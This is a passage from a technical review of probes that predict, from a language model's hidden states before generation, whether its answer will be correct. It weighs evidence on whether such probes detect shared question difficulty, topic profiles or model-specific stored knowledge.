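# Testing whether pre-generation correctness probes track a specific model's knowledge

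## What these probes predict and what they might be reading

A pre-generation correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts, before a language model starts its answer to a question, whether that answer will be correct. Its input is the numbers the model computes internally while processing the question. Researchers have built such probes for trivia, mathematics and programming, and the predictions are often good. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass the tests, with a score of 0.881 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used such predictions to send each mathematics question to a suitable model in a pool. They matched the best single model on the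 MATH benchmark while cutting running costs by up to 70%.

A probe could predict a model's failures well without picking up anything about what that particular model has learned, because some questions are hard for nearly every model and a question's wording often reveals its difficulty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to output P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer to a question. They acknowledged in a footnote that such a model might only be learning how hard a question is for anyone, and not whether it knows the answer itself.

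### The hidden state, the probe and the score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. In the small model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), each hidden state has 2,048 entries. Probing studies usually take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. By that point the model has processed the whole question but generated nothing, and a single linear map converts the top layer's vector into the model's scores for the first token of its answer.

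Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, followed a typical training procedure. They put sets of one thousand to ten thousand questions to the target model, meaning the model whose right and wrong answers the probe is to predict. They then graded the answers; for trivia, an answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted form of the true one. Each question thereby received a label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They also recorded the target model's hidden state *h* at the question's final token, at every fifth layer. Logistic regression then searched for a list of weights *w*, one for each entry of *h*, and a constant *b*, such that

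*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

came close to the labels. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that *p* can serve as a predicted probability of a correct answer. A classifier of this form is a linear probe, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the same formula for its probes on multiple-choice questions. To test the probe on questions it had not met in training, Ashuach and colleagues split each set into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine and scored the tenth, and repeated this for every part.

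*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method. It finds a direction by taking the difference between the average hidden state of correctly answered questions and that of incorrectly answered ones. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, 160 labelled examples gave a robust direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. The early layers predicted poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle layers. P(IK) takes more computation to train, because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model together with an extra output, using labels from 30 sampled answers per question.

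All of these recipes use correctness only in the labels, so fitting will pick up any property of the hidden state that correlates with right answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the model does not necessarily use a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the target model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it answered incorrectly, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC doesn't require a cut-off and isn't inflated when the target model is nearly always right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, always predicting success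 is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC does depend on the mix of questions, however. Adding both trivial and hopeless questions to a test set will usually raise it, even though the probe is no better.

### Three things that go along with a right answer

Shared difficulty is the part of a question's difficulty that is common to most models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models in the HELM benchmark collection both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Some of this difficulty is reflected in surface features of the text. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657.

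Hidden states carry information about general difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. The probes recovered the human ranking with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results also predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, which they took as a sign that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty. This result does not quite support that conclusion, because what is hard for language models in general will also differ from what is hard for students, and a comparison with human ratings cannot separate that shared difficulty from difficulty specific to one model.

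A topic profile is a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses by subject. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A probe that only detects history questions and predicts wrong answers for them will do well on such a model. The effect can be large. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy was skewed towards 0 or 1 depending on the domain.

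The topic profile is easy to misjudge because it is specific to the model but can be measured without access to the model's internals. An outsider can ask the model a few thousand questions, record which ones it answers correctly, and train a classifier on the text of the questions. Such outside predictors are called assessors, and *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark that pairs them with language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated questions on 18 scales of demand, including five fields of knowledge. They estimated each model's ability on each scale from its test results, then used the ratings to predict its success on new questions.

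One predictor can also combine a topic profile with shared difficulty. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the correctness records of eight models, with the target model's name in the prompt. Given only the question and the name, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model's record. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to overlap in the questions that models get right.

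A probe may therefore predict one model's correctness and no other's without using any internal signal of whether that model knows the answer. If the probe relies on the model's topic profile, the hidden state supplies only the question's topic. The information about the model is in the probe's weights, which the regression fitted to the model's record of right and wrong answers.

Privileged knowledge is information about the target model's correctness that is present in its hidden states but can't be recovered from the question or from other models. Suppose two questions ask for the birth years of two equally obscure painters from the same country and period, and the model has learned only one of the dates. The questions don't differ in topic or general difficulty, so if the hidden states differ in a way that predicts which answer will be right, that difference is privileged. Ashuach and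 colleagues took the idea from the philosophy of mind, where epistemic privilege means an agent's special access to its own internal states. No experiment can prove that the information is unavailable elsewhere. An experiment can only compare predictions from the model's hidden states with those of the outside predictors researchers have tried, and a better outside predictor might always do as well.

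In the notation of Ashuach and colleagues,

*h* ≈ *z*_public ⊕ *z*_private.

The public part holds features of the question that any model could pick up while processing it, such as its domain and the kinds of people or places it names. The private part holds states of the particular model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. The sign ⊕ means that the two are combined, not that some entries of the vector are public and the rest private. The split is an assumption that helps to organise the experiments. Seo and colleagues make the same division into a question side and a model side. Neither formula has a separate term for the topic profile, which comes from the public part and the target model's record.

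### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results.

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | right | right | high |
| 100 | right | wrong | middle |
| 100 | wrong | right | middle |
| 200 | wrong | wrong | low |

The score in the last column reflects only shared difficulty. It is highest for the 600 joint successes, lowest for the 200 joint failures, and the same intermediate value for all 200 disputed questions.

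Model A answers 700 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, which makes 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs. The 600 questions that both models get right rank above all 300 of A's failures, which gives 180,000 correctly ordered pairs. The 100 questions that only A gets right rank above the 200 that both models get wrong, which adds 20,000. They tie with the 100 that only B gets right, and each of these 10,000 ties counts as half a pair, which adds 5,000. The total is 205,000 out of 210,000, an AUROC of 0.976. On the 200 questions that only one model gets right, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. By symmetry, the same score also predicts B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.976.

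Privileged knowledge would barely raise the overall AUROC. If a probe ranked the disputed questions perfectly for A, it would order 5,000 more pairs correctly and raise the overall AUROC by 0.024. If it ranked them with an AUROC of 0.6, the overall AUROC would rise by less than 0.005. Real probes don't rank the agreed questions perfectly, which makes privileged knowledge even harder to detect, because a probe can improve a good deal on the full set just by predicting general difficulty better.

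A probe that perfectly read the wrong model's private state would still score fairly well. For example, a score that is 1 whenever B will be right and 0 otherwise predicts A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.762, even though it ranks every disputed pair in the wrong order.

The proportions are realistic. Models A and B agree on 80% of the questions, about the rate Ashuach and colleagues measured on factual questions. The correlation between their right-or-wrong records is 0.52. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 on a mix of older benchmarks and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro among 15 current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

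Restricting the test to disputed questions (the disagreement subset) removes the help of shared difficulty but not of topic profiles. If the questions that only A gets right are mostly about science and those that only B gets right are mostly about history, a text classifier trained on A's record will separate them. Chen's results suggest that this may be rare among the strongest models. Chen trained a simple text classifier to pick the best model for each question, and it captured only 9% of the possible gain over always using the best single model, with a confidence interval that included zero. Stronger text-based methods did no better. However, each benchmark supplied only 100 to 200 questions, which is little data for learning 15 profiles.

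### What depends on the answer

A developer who updates a model may want to keep using the old probe. If the probe relies on shared difficulty, its scores will remain useful because hard questions mostly stay hard, and they will also be useful for a different model, as they are for B in the example. A probe that relies on the topic profile will work until the update changes that profile. After extra training on medical texts, for example, it would keep giving medical questions lower scores until somebody refitted it to a new record. If the probe relies on privileged knowledge, its scores could rise for exactly the facts the model had newly learned, provided that the update left the relevant direction in the hidden states intact. Changes smaller than an update can also affect how well probes work. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its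 success rate on mathematics rose from 0.866 to 0.920, while the AUROC of linear probes trained for each setting fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

Probing a model requires access to its hidden states, which users of a closed commercial model do not have. A text classifier needs only questions and graded answers. Seo and colleagues use a small text classifier to estimate how much of a probe's score the question alone accounts for. They call this estimate the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

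Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the wording of the question. On TriviaQA, the source of the training data for both, the text classifier scored higher for five of six models (0.852 against 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B). On three other factual datasets, about cities, notable people and Olympic medals, the probe scored higher in 17 of 18 comparisons. They concluded that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence. The result shows that the probe transfers better than the text classifier to new kinds of question. But another language model's hidden states might have transferred just as well, and the study didn't test this because text embeddings were the only outside representation it compared.

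The last issue is what a score is evidence of. Kadavath and colleagues wanted P(IK) as a step towards honest models, which have to recognise what they do and do not know. Others might want to check whether an attempt to delete a fact from a model has worked. For either purpose, a low score is informative only if it depends on what the model has stored. If it depends on shared difficulty, it shows only that the question is obscure, which one could have learned without the model.

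Some researchers think probes detect only properties of the question, and that anything specific to the model comes from its record of right and wrong answers. Others think probes also detect what that particular model has stored. To test this, researchers compare a self-probe, trained on the target model's own hidden states, with an external probe, which predicts the same right and wrong answers from another model's hidden states. They compare the two first on all questions and then on the disagreement subset. They also train facts into a model or remove them, and check whether this changes the scores of a frozen probe fitted beforehand.

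## The view that probes read the question rather than the model

Seo and colleagues argue that much of the published success at predicting language models' errors comes from the test questions. They say a probe trained on a standard dataset mostly learns which kinds of question tend to be labelled "wrong", and that a classifier could learn much of this from the text alone. They give examples of how labels can be predicted from the questions, and they estimate how much of a probe's score could come from the text, using a measure called the AQE.

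### How a question gives away its label

Some labels are predictable because the answer key is incomplete. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but is labelled wrong. Many people have worked in more than one field, so a probe can score well by detecting this kind of question and predicting failure every time. The probe's score would drop if the answer key were complete, even though the model's knowledge had not changed. Mintaka, a set of 20,000 trivia questions, deals with this problem by adding constraints to a question until only one answer fits.

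A question's domain also predicts its label, because the model's accuracy varies by topic. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned to predict wrong answers to history questions will also predict them for questions about Lincoln, so it fails where information about the model's own knowledge would have helped.

The form of a question matters too, because guessing works better for some forms than for others. On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions that asked for a number. A probe can use this difference without any information about what the model has stored.

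Seo and colleagues list further shortcuts, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), and expect that others remain undiscovered. Since nobody can be sure of removing every shortcut by hand, they try to measure the shortcuts' combined effect.

### The AQE step by step

Seo and colleagues call the public part of the hidden state *s* the question side, *s*_Q, and the private part the model side, *s*_M. They write *A* for the score that a classifier reaches with a given input, and assume that

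*A*(*s*_Q, *s*_M) ≈ *A*(*s*_Q) + *A*(*s*_M).

An ordinary probe gives the left-hand side, and subtracting *A*(*s*_Q) from it would leave the model side's contribution. No one can remove the model side from a hidden state to measure *A*(*s*_Q) directly, so Seo and colleagues estimate it with a different model.

LLaMA-3-8B answers the questions, and a grader labels each answer right or wrong. sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters to LLaMA's 8 billion, then turns each question into a vector. A small three-layer neural network learns to predict the labels from these vectors, and an identically built probe learns to predict them from LLaMA's hidden states. The AQE is the AUROC of the sBERT version on test questions. The probe's AUROC minus the AQE is their estimate of what the model side contributes.

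The method works only if sBERT recognises topics and question types about as well as LLaMA does and stores so few facts that its gaps in knowledge are unrelated to LLaMA's.

Seo and colleagues say that sBERT's prediction uses no information about the target model. Its input contains none, but its labels do, because they record which questions the target model answered correctly. The AQE therefore includes the target model's topic profile as well as shared difficulty, and a test of privileged knowledge needs it to include both.

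For LLaMA-3-8B, the AQE was 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.701 on HotpotQA, 0.684 on HaluEval, 0.681 on SimpleQuestions and 0.667 on Mintaka. Earlier studies had reported AUROCs above 0.80 for predicting errors on datasets like these. On ParaRel, a classifier without access to the target model's hidden states also exceeds 0.80.

Seo and colleagues also used ParaRel to test what happens when the domain stops being useful. They trained on 15 of its 31 domains, then tested once on new questions from those 15 and once on questions from the other 16.

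| ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B | Probe | AQE | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains in training and test | 0.8876 | 0.8261 | 0.0615 |
| Different domains in training and test | 0.7034 | 0.5755 | 0.1279 |

On unfamiliar domains, the probe lost almost half of its margin over guessing. Removing yes-or-no and two-option questions from HotpotQA had a similar effect, lowering the probe's AUROC from 0.806 to 0.732 and the AQE to 0.554.

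A comparison with a simpler predictor also supports this view. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. When training and test shared domains, this average had an AUROC of 0.692 on ParaRel, far below the probe. On different domains it reached 0.731 and beat the probe, which used 4,096 numbers as input. The probe had apparently overfitted to the subjects in its training set. Seo and colleagues regard this confidence measure as close to pure model-side information. That seems too strong, because nearly every model will be more confident about a famous fact, so confidence can also reflect how hard a question is for models in general.

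### Why the remainder is hard to interpret

The remainder on ParaRel doubled when the domains differed. Seo and colleagues take this to mean that probes rely more on model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. But the way AUROC is calculated could produce the same pattern by itself.

Taken literally, the formula above would give two useless sources, with an AUROC of 0.5 each, a perfect combined score of 1. The subtraction needs only a weaker assumption, namely that the same model-side information always adds the same amount, however much the question already reveals. This is false as well, and a standard model of two independent signals shows by how much. Suppose that among right answers, and again among wrong ones, the two signals are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Let *z* be the value at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the AUROC. Then the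 best combination of the signals satisfies

*z*²_both = *z*²_Q + *z*²_M.

If a model-side signal scores an AUROC of 0.75 alone and the question reveals nothing, the combined AUROC is also 0.75, and the remainder above the question-only score of 0.5 is 0.25. If the question alone scores 0.85, adding the same signal brings the combined AUROC to 0.89, and the remainder is only 0.04.

For ParaRel, the same formula gives a model-side signal of 0.78 when the domains match and 0.69 when they differ, the reverse of the order that the subtraction suggests. Neither value is a reliable estimate, because real signals overlap and may not be normally distributed. But the values do show that the two remainders can't be compared with each other, and that neither can be treated as the share of a probe's score that comes from the model's knowledge.

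One can also give a single classifier both sources and measure how much the hidden states improve it, which avoids the subtraction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did something similar with hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a response, before it had stated an answer. The baseline combined features of the question with the probabilities the model had assigned to its tokens. Its AUROC was 0.681, and that of the hidden states alone was 0.683. Subtraction would give a difference of only 0.002, yet adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05. The study calls this increase small and unresolved, and makes no claim about how much of the information in the hidden states is about difficulty.

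The AQE's other weakness biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If one question is about a world-famous singer and another is about an obscure one, a tiny embedding model like sBERT may encode little more than "music" for both, whereas the training data of most large language models will include far more about the famous singer. The difference in difficulty is then public information, but sBERT doesn't capture it, so the subtraction counts it as knowledge specific to LLaMA. sBERT encodes few facts, which is supposed to keep model-side information out of the AQE but also makes sBERT a poor measure of how obscure a question is. Later studies use larger embedding models as baselines, which should reduce this error.

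So the remainder is too small when the AQE is high and too large when the embedding model is weak. The AQE itself is easier to interpret, because it can be read as a minimum. Anyone with the questions and the model's record of right and wrong answers can reach at least 0.826 on ParaRel, and a better embedding model could only raise that figure.

### Another language model as the predictor

A full-sized language model estimates obscurity better than sBERT does, so Xiao and colleagues provide a harder test by having language models predict each other's correctness as well as their own.

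Xiao and colleagues worked mainly with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Each target model answered in free text, averaging 198 tokens, and a judge model graded the responses against the true answers. This gave roughly 10,000 training examples per target. They then fine-tuned a language model to output "yes" or "no" when asked whether the target was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Their Generalized Correctness Model is Qwen3-8B trained this way on the combined records of eight targets with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

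The best-known version takes the target model's response as input along with the question, so it can check the answer against its own knowledge of the subject. A pre-generation probe can't do this because it runs before there is a response. Xiao and colleagues also trained versions with less input, which had these AUROCs for predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct.

| What the predictor reads | Trained on the target's record | Trained on eight models' records |
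|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and chosen answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

Only the bottom row is comparable with a pre-generation probe. Even in that row, the records of seven other models raised the AUROC by 0.046. Those records contain nothing about which facts Llama 3.1 8B in particular has learned, so the gain must come from a better measure of general difficulty.

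Xiao and colleagues also removed the target's name from the prompt of the version that is given the answer letter. The AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, though accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763. The predictor could thus rank the answers almost as well without information about which model gave them, and it still did better than a predictor trained on the target's record alone (AUROC 0.810).

To look for self-knowledge directly, Xiao and colleagues trained the models in each pair to predict their own and each other's correctness from the question alone. They highlight the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 70B, which was 77.6% for Llama itself and 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. The AUROCs are more informative than these accuracies. Llama 3 70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either predictor.

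| Pair | Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 |

Self-prediction does better in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. Some models are better predictors than others, which can hide an advantage or create a false one in any single row. Averaging within each pair removes this problem, because each model then appears once as its own predictor and once as the other's. The average for self-prediction is higher in all three pairs, but only by 0.005 to 0.013. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting itself differed by 0.011 between two experiments (0.730 and 0.719), so a gap of this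 size could easily be noise from training.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Their results support this for predictions over a whole benchmark, but are weaker evidence that no such information exists. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, a perfect reading of one model's private state added only 0.024 to the overall AUROC. An average advantage of 0.009 on a full test set is therefore compatible with a good deal of private information about disputed questions. Tests on the disagreement subset are better suited to finding it.

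Training could also have missed the model's private information. Fine-tuning reinforces any change that improves the prediction, and a question's general difficulty is a widely available signal that is easy to learn. A model might learn to predict from difficulty and never learn to use the information in its hidden states about a particular fact.

When the predictors could see the responses, other models sometimes predicted a model's correctness much better than the model itself did. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. The result shows that a stronger model grades answers better, but it is not evidence about what Llama's hidden states contain before it answers.

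### Twenty models asked whether they can answer

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared many more models, but they studied the models' self-reports and trained no probes on hidden states. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's capacity to judge whether it can handle a particular question, in a way that is specific to that model and doesn't involve attempting the question. This is close to privileged knowledge, but the model must also be able to report it.

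Between February and April 2026, Moran and Whiting tested 20 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used questions from six benchmarks covering factual knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. One benchmark, SQuAD, normally tests reading comprehension, but they withheld the passages so that it tested general knowledge. Before answering each question, the model had to say, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without extra help. They then compared these judgements with the models' results.

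Yes-or-no judgements are hard to compare between models because models differ in how readily they say yes. Suppose one model says yes to the easiest 30% of questions and another to the easiest 80%. They rank the questions identically, but they give different replies to half of them, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each reply as a continuous, normally distributed signal cut off at a threshold specific to the model. It estimates the correlation between the underlying signals, which would be 1 in this example.

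If these signals followed the same scale of difficulty in all models, one common factor would explain most of their variation. The largest factor explained 55% of the variation on SQuAD, 48% on the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro, and 36% on LegalBench, a set of questions about contracts. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The thresholds were fairly stable: models that said yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others.

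However, the second-largest factors are too big to ignore, explaining 29% of the variation on SQuAD and 31% on LegalBench, where the two leading factors are almost equal. Moran and Whiting attribute part of the size of these factors to models that output yes almost always or almost never, whose correlations are hard to estimate. That may be right for SQuAD, but a single scale describes LegalBench poorly. The statistical model failed on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, and Moran and Whiting treat the factors from those benchmarks as exploratory.

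A second factor isn't necessarily self-knowledge, since two groups of models might just respond to different features of a question. So Moran and Whiting also tested whether differences in confidence matched differences in performance. For every pair of models, they took the questions where one said yes and the other said no, and checked whether the one that said yes tended to do better. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the match is perfect. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems.

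Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. A model that is stronger overall, and answers yes more often, will produce a positive τ even if it cannot tell which questions it is good at. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except the competition problems of the MATH dataset. There, many models trained for step-by-step reasoning had solved the problem while explaining how confident they were. The relation was concentrated in pairs where only one model had this training, with a median τ of 0.129. That model's stated confidence reflects an attempt at the problem, so the result provides little evidence of what it could have known beforehand.

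Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own judgement with the consensus, the average of all the models' yes-or-no replies. They measured a model's own judgement by asking it 20 times and taking the share of yes replies. These are the AUROCs for predicting the named model's correctness on SQuAD, along with those of a simple classifier that used features of the question text such as its length and type.

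| Model | Own judgement | Consensus | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |

The consensus isn't trained on a model's past results, so it can't have learned how that model's accuracy varies by topic. Its success comes from shared difficulty, apart from the one vote the target model may contribute. Shared difficulty alone predicted Claude 3 Haiku's errors much better than the model itself did.

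The last column is relevant to the AQE. Simple features of the wording were almost useless on these questions, while other language models could judge their difficulty quite well. sBERT extracts much more from a question than these features do, but the gap between the simple features and the language models shows how much public information a weak method can miss.

How far these findings apply to probes depends on whether they concern the models' statements or their results. The lack of model-specific stated confidence is weak evidence about hidden states, because a yes-or-no reply can leave out information the model has computed. Moran and Whiting found such information in the short explanations models wrote before replying. On LegalBench, Gemini Flash's own judgement had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier using surface features of the question reached 0.662, and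 adding features of Gemini's explanation, such as hedging words and length, raised this to 0.788. If the explanation contains information that the reply lacks, the hidden states may contain it too, and a probe trained on thousands of graded answers could detect it.

The pattern in the models' results matters for any probe, because those results are the labels it has to predict. On SQuAD, one factor explained about 68% of the variation in which questions the models answered correctly. A self-probe tested on all the questions can get a high score from that factor alone. The consensus reached an AUROC of about 0.75 without training on any model's record, so a self-probe's AUROC of 0.75 on these questions would not show that it had found anything specific to its model.

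## The view that probes read what a particular model has stored

A language model has to retrieve stored information to answer a question about a person or a film, and much of this retrieval happens while it is still processing the question. A probe could therefore pick up what that particular model has stored. Research on how models recall facts gives some reason to expect this.

### How a model recalls a fact

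In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple"). Each layer of these models has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Geva and colleagues switched off parts of this computation and measured the effect.

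They describe recall as a three-step process. In the early and middle layers, the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name gathers information about the subject. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers picks out the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state and copies it to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

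Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's hidden state contained by converting it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the map that normally produces the model's output. For "Joe Montana", the highest-scoring tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP sublayers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention sublayer most strongly promoted the token that the model then output.

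A probe at the last token of the name could detect how much the model has retrieved about the subject. A probe at the last token of the prompt, where most pre-generation probes take their input, could detect whether the model has found the requested attribute.

Newer models vary in which sublayers contribute most to recalling facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLP sublayers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but that early attention sublayers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. This makes little difference to a probe, because it reads the hidden state, which includes the output of both kinds of sublayer.

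However, both studies included only facts the models got right, so neither shows how hidden states differ when recall fails. The mechanism also doesn't imply that the signal is specific to one model. Nearly every model will retrieve a lot about a famous quarterback and little about an obscure one, so the amount retrieved partly reflects how hard a question is for models in general.

### KEEN, a probe on the subject's name

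Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, based a probe on this account of recall. The probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), predicts what share of questions about a subject a model will answer correctly, using only the model's hidden states for the subject's name. It therefore gives one score per subject, whereas most pre-generation probes give one per question.

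Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They turned entries in the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where was Napoleon born?", averaging 5.3 per subject. The label *y* for each subject was the share of these questions that the model answered correctly. For George Washington and the model Pythia 12B, it was 0.67.

They then gave the model the prompt "This document describes", followed by the subject's name, and recorded the hidden state at the name's last token in three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled each entry to run from 0 to 1 across subjects and averaged the three vectors into one vector *z*. The prediction is

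*ŷ* = σ(*θ* · *z*),

where σ is the same squeezing function as before and *θ* is a list of weights. Training chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between *ŷ* and *y*. The test subjects, 20% of the total, did not appear in training.

The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the models' accuracy on these subjects. For comparison, it includes page views for the subject's Wikipedia article and the same kind of probe trained on the output of the last attention sublayer.

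| Model | KEEN | Last attention output | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Squaring these correlations shows that KEEN accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy, and page views for 6% to 10%.

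KEEN also worked for longer texts. Gottesman and Geva trained it to predict the share of claims in a model-written biography that Wikipedia would support, and its predictions correlated with the actual shares at between 0.66 and 0.77 for two models. Probes trained only on the short questions still reached a correlation of about 0.6 on the biographies, so they had learned more than which question templates are hard. KEEN gave lower scores to subjects about which a model more often declined to answer.

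The comparison with page views is less impressive than it looks, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits and page views are very uneven, with a few subjects getting far more than the rest. Suppose that accuracy depended perfectly on the logarithm of page views, and that these logarithms were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, so that a subject one standard deviation above the average had about seven times the typical number of views. The correlation between accuracy and the raw number of views would still be only 2/√(e⁴ − 1) = 0.27. Gottesman and Geva also tried a logarithmic version, and KEEN stayed ahead in every comparison, though its lead for Vicuna 13B's biographies shrank to 0.01 (0.66 against 0.65).

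Even on a better scale, page views are a weak stand-in for difficulty. They measure how often people look up a subject, not how much text about it is in the training data or how hard the questions are.

KEEN may also be using topic profiles. Gottesman and Geva built a version of the probe that uses scores for only 50 vocabulary tokens, and its correlations with accuracy were still 0.48 to 0.64. Tokens that strongly raised the predicted accuracy included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". For example, the football club AC Milan had a high score for "Players", and Pythia 12B answered 75% of the questions about the club correctly, compared with 35% for the average subject. Gottesman and Geva see such tokens as markers of clusters in the model's knowledge. But an outsider could also learn from the model's record that it does well on football clubs, and questions about clubs may be easier for every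 model.

Gottesman and Geva didn't test whether one language model's hidden states predict another's accuracy. LLaMA2 13B's hidden states might have predicted Pythia 12B's accuracy just as well as Pythia's own did. The study's results show that hidden states predict a model's accuracy much better than page views do, which is compatible with either view of what the probes detect.

### Adding a document to the question

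Kadavath and colleagues provide another kind of evidence by keeping a question the same and changing the text around it. They fine-tuned a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that it can answer a question, which they call P(IK). For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without documents.

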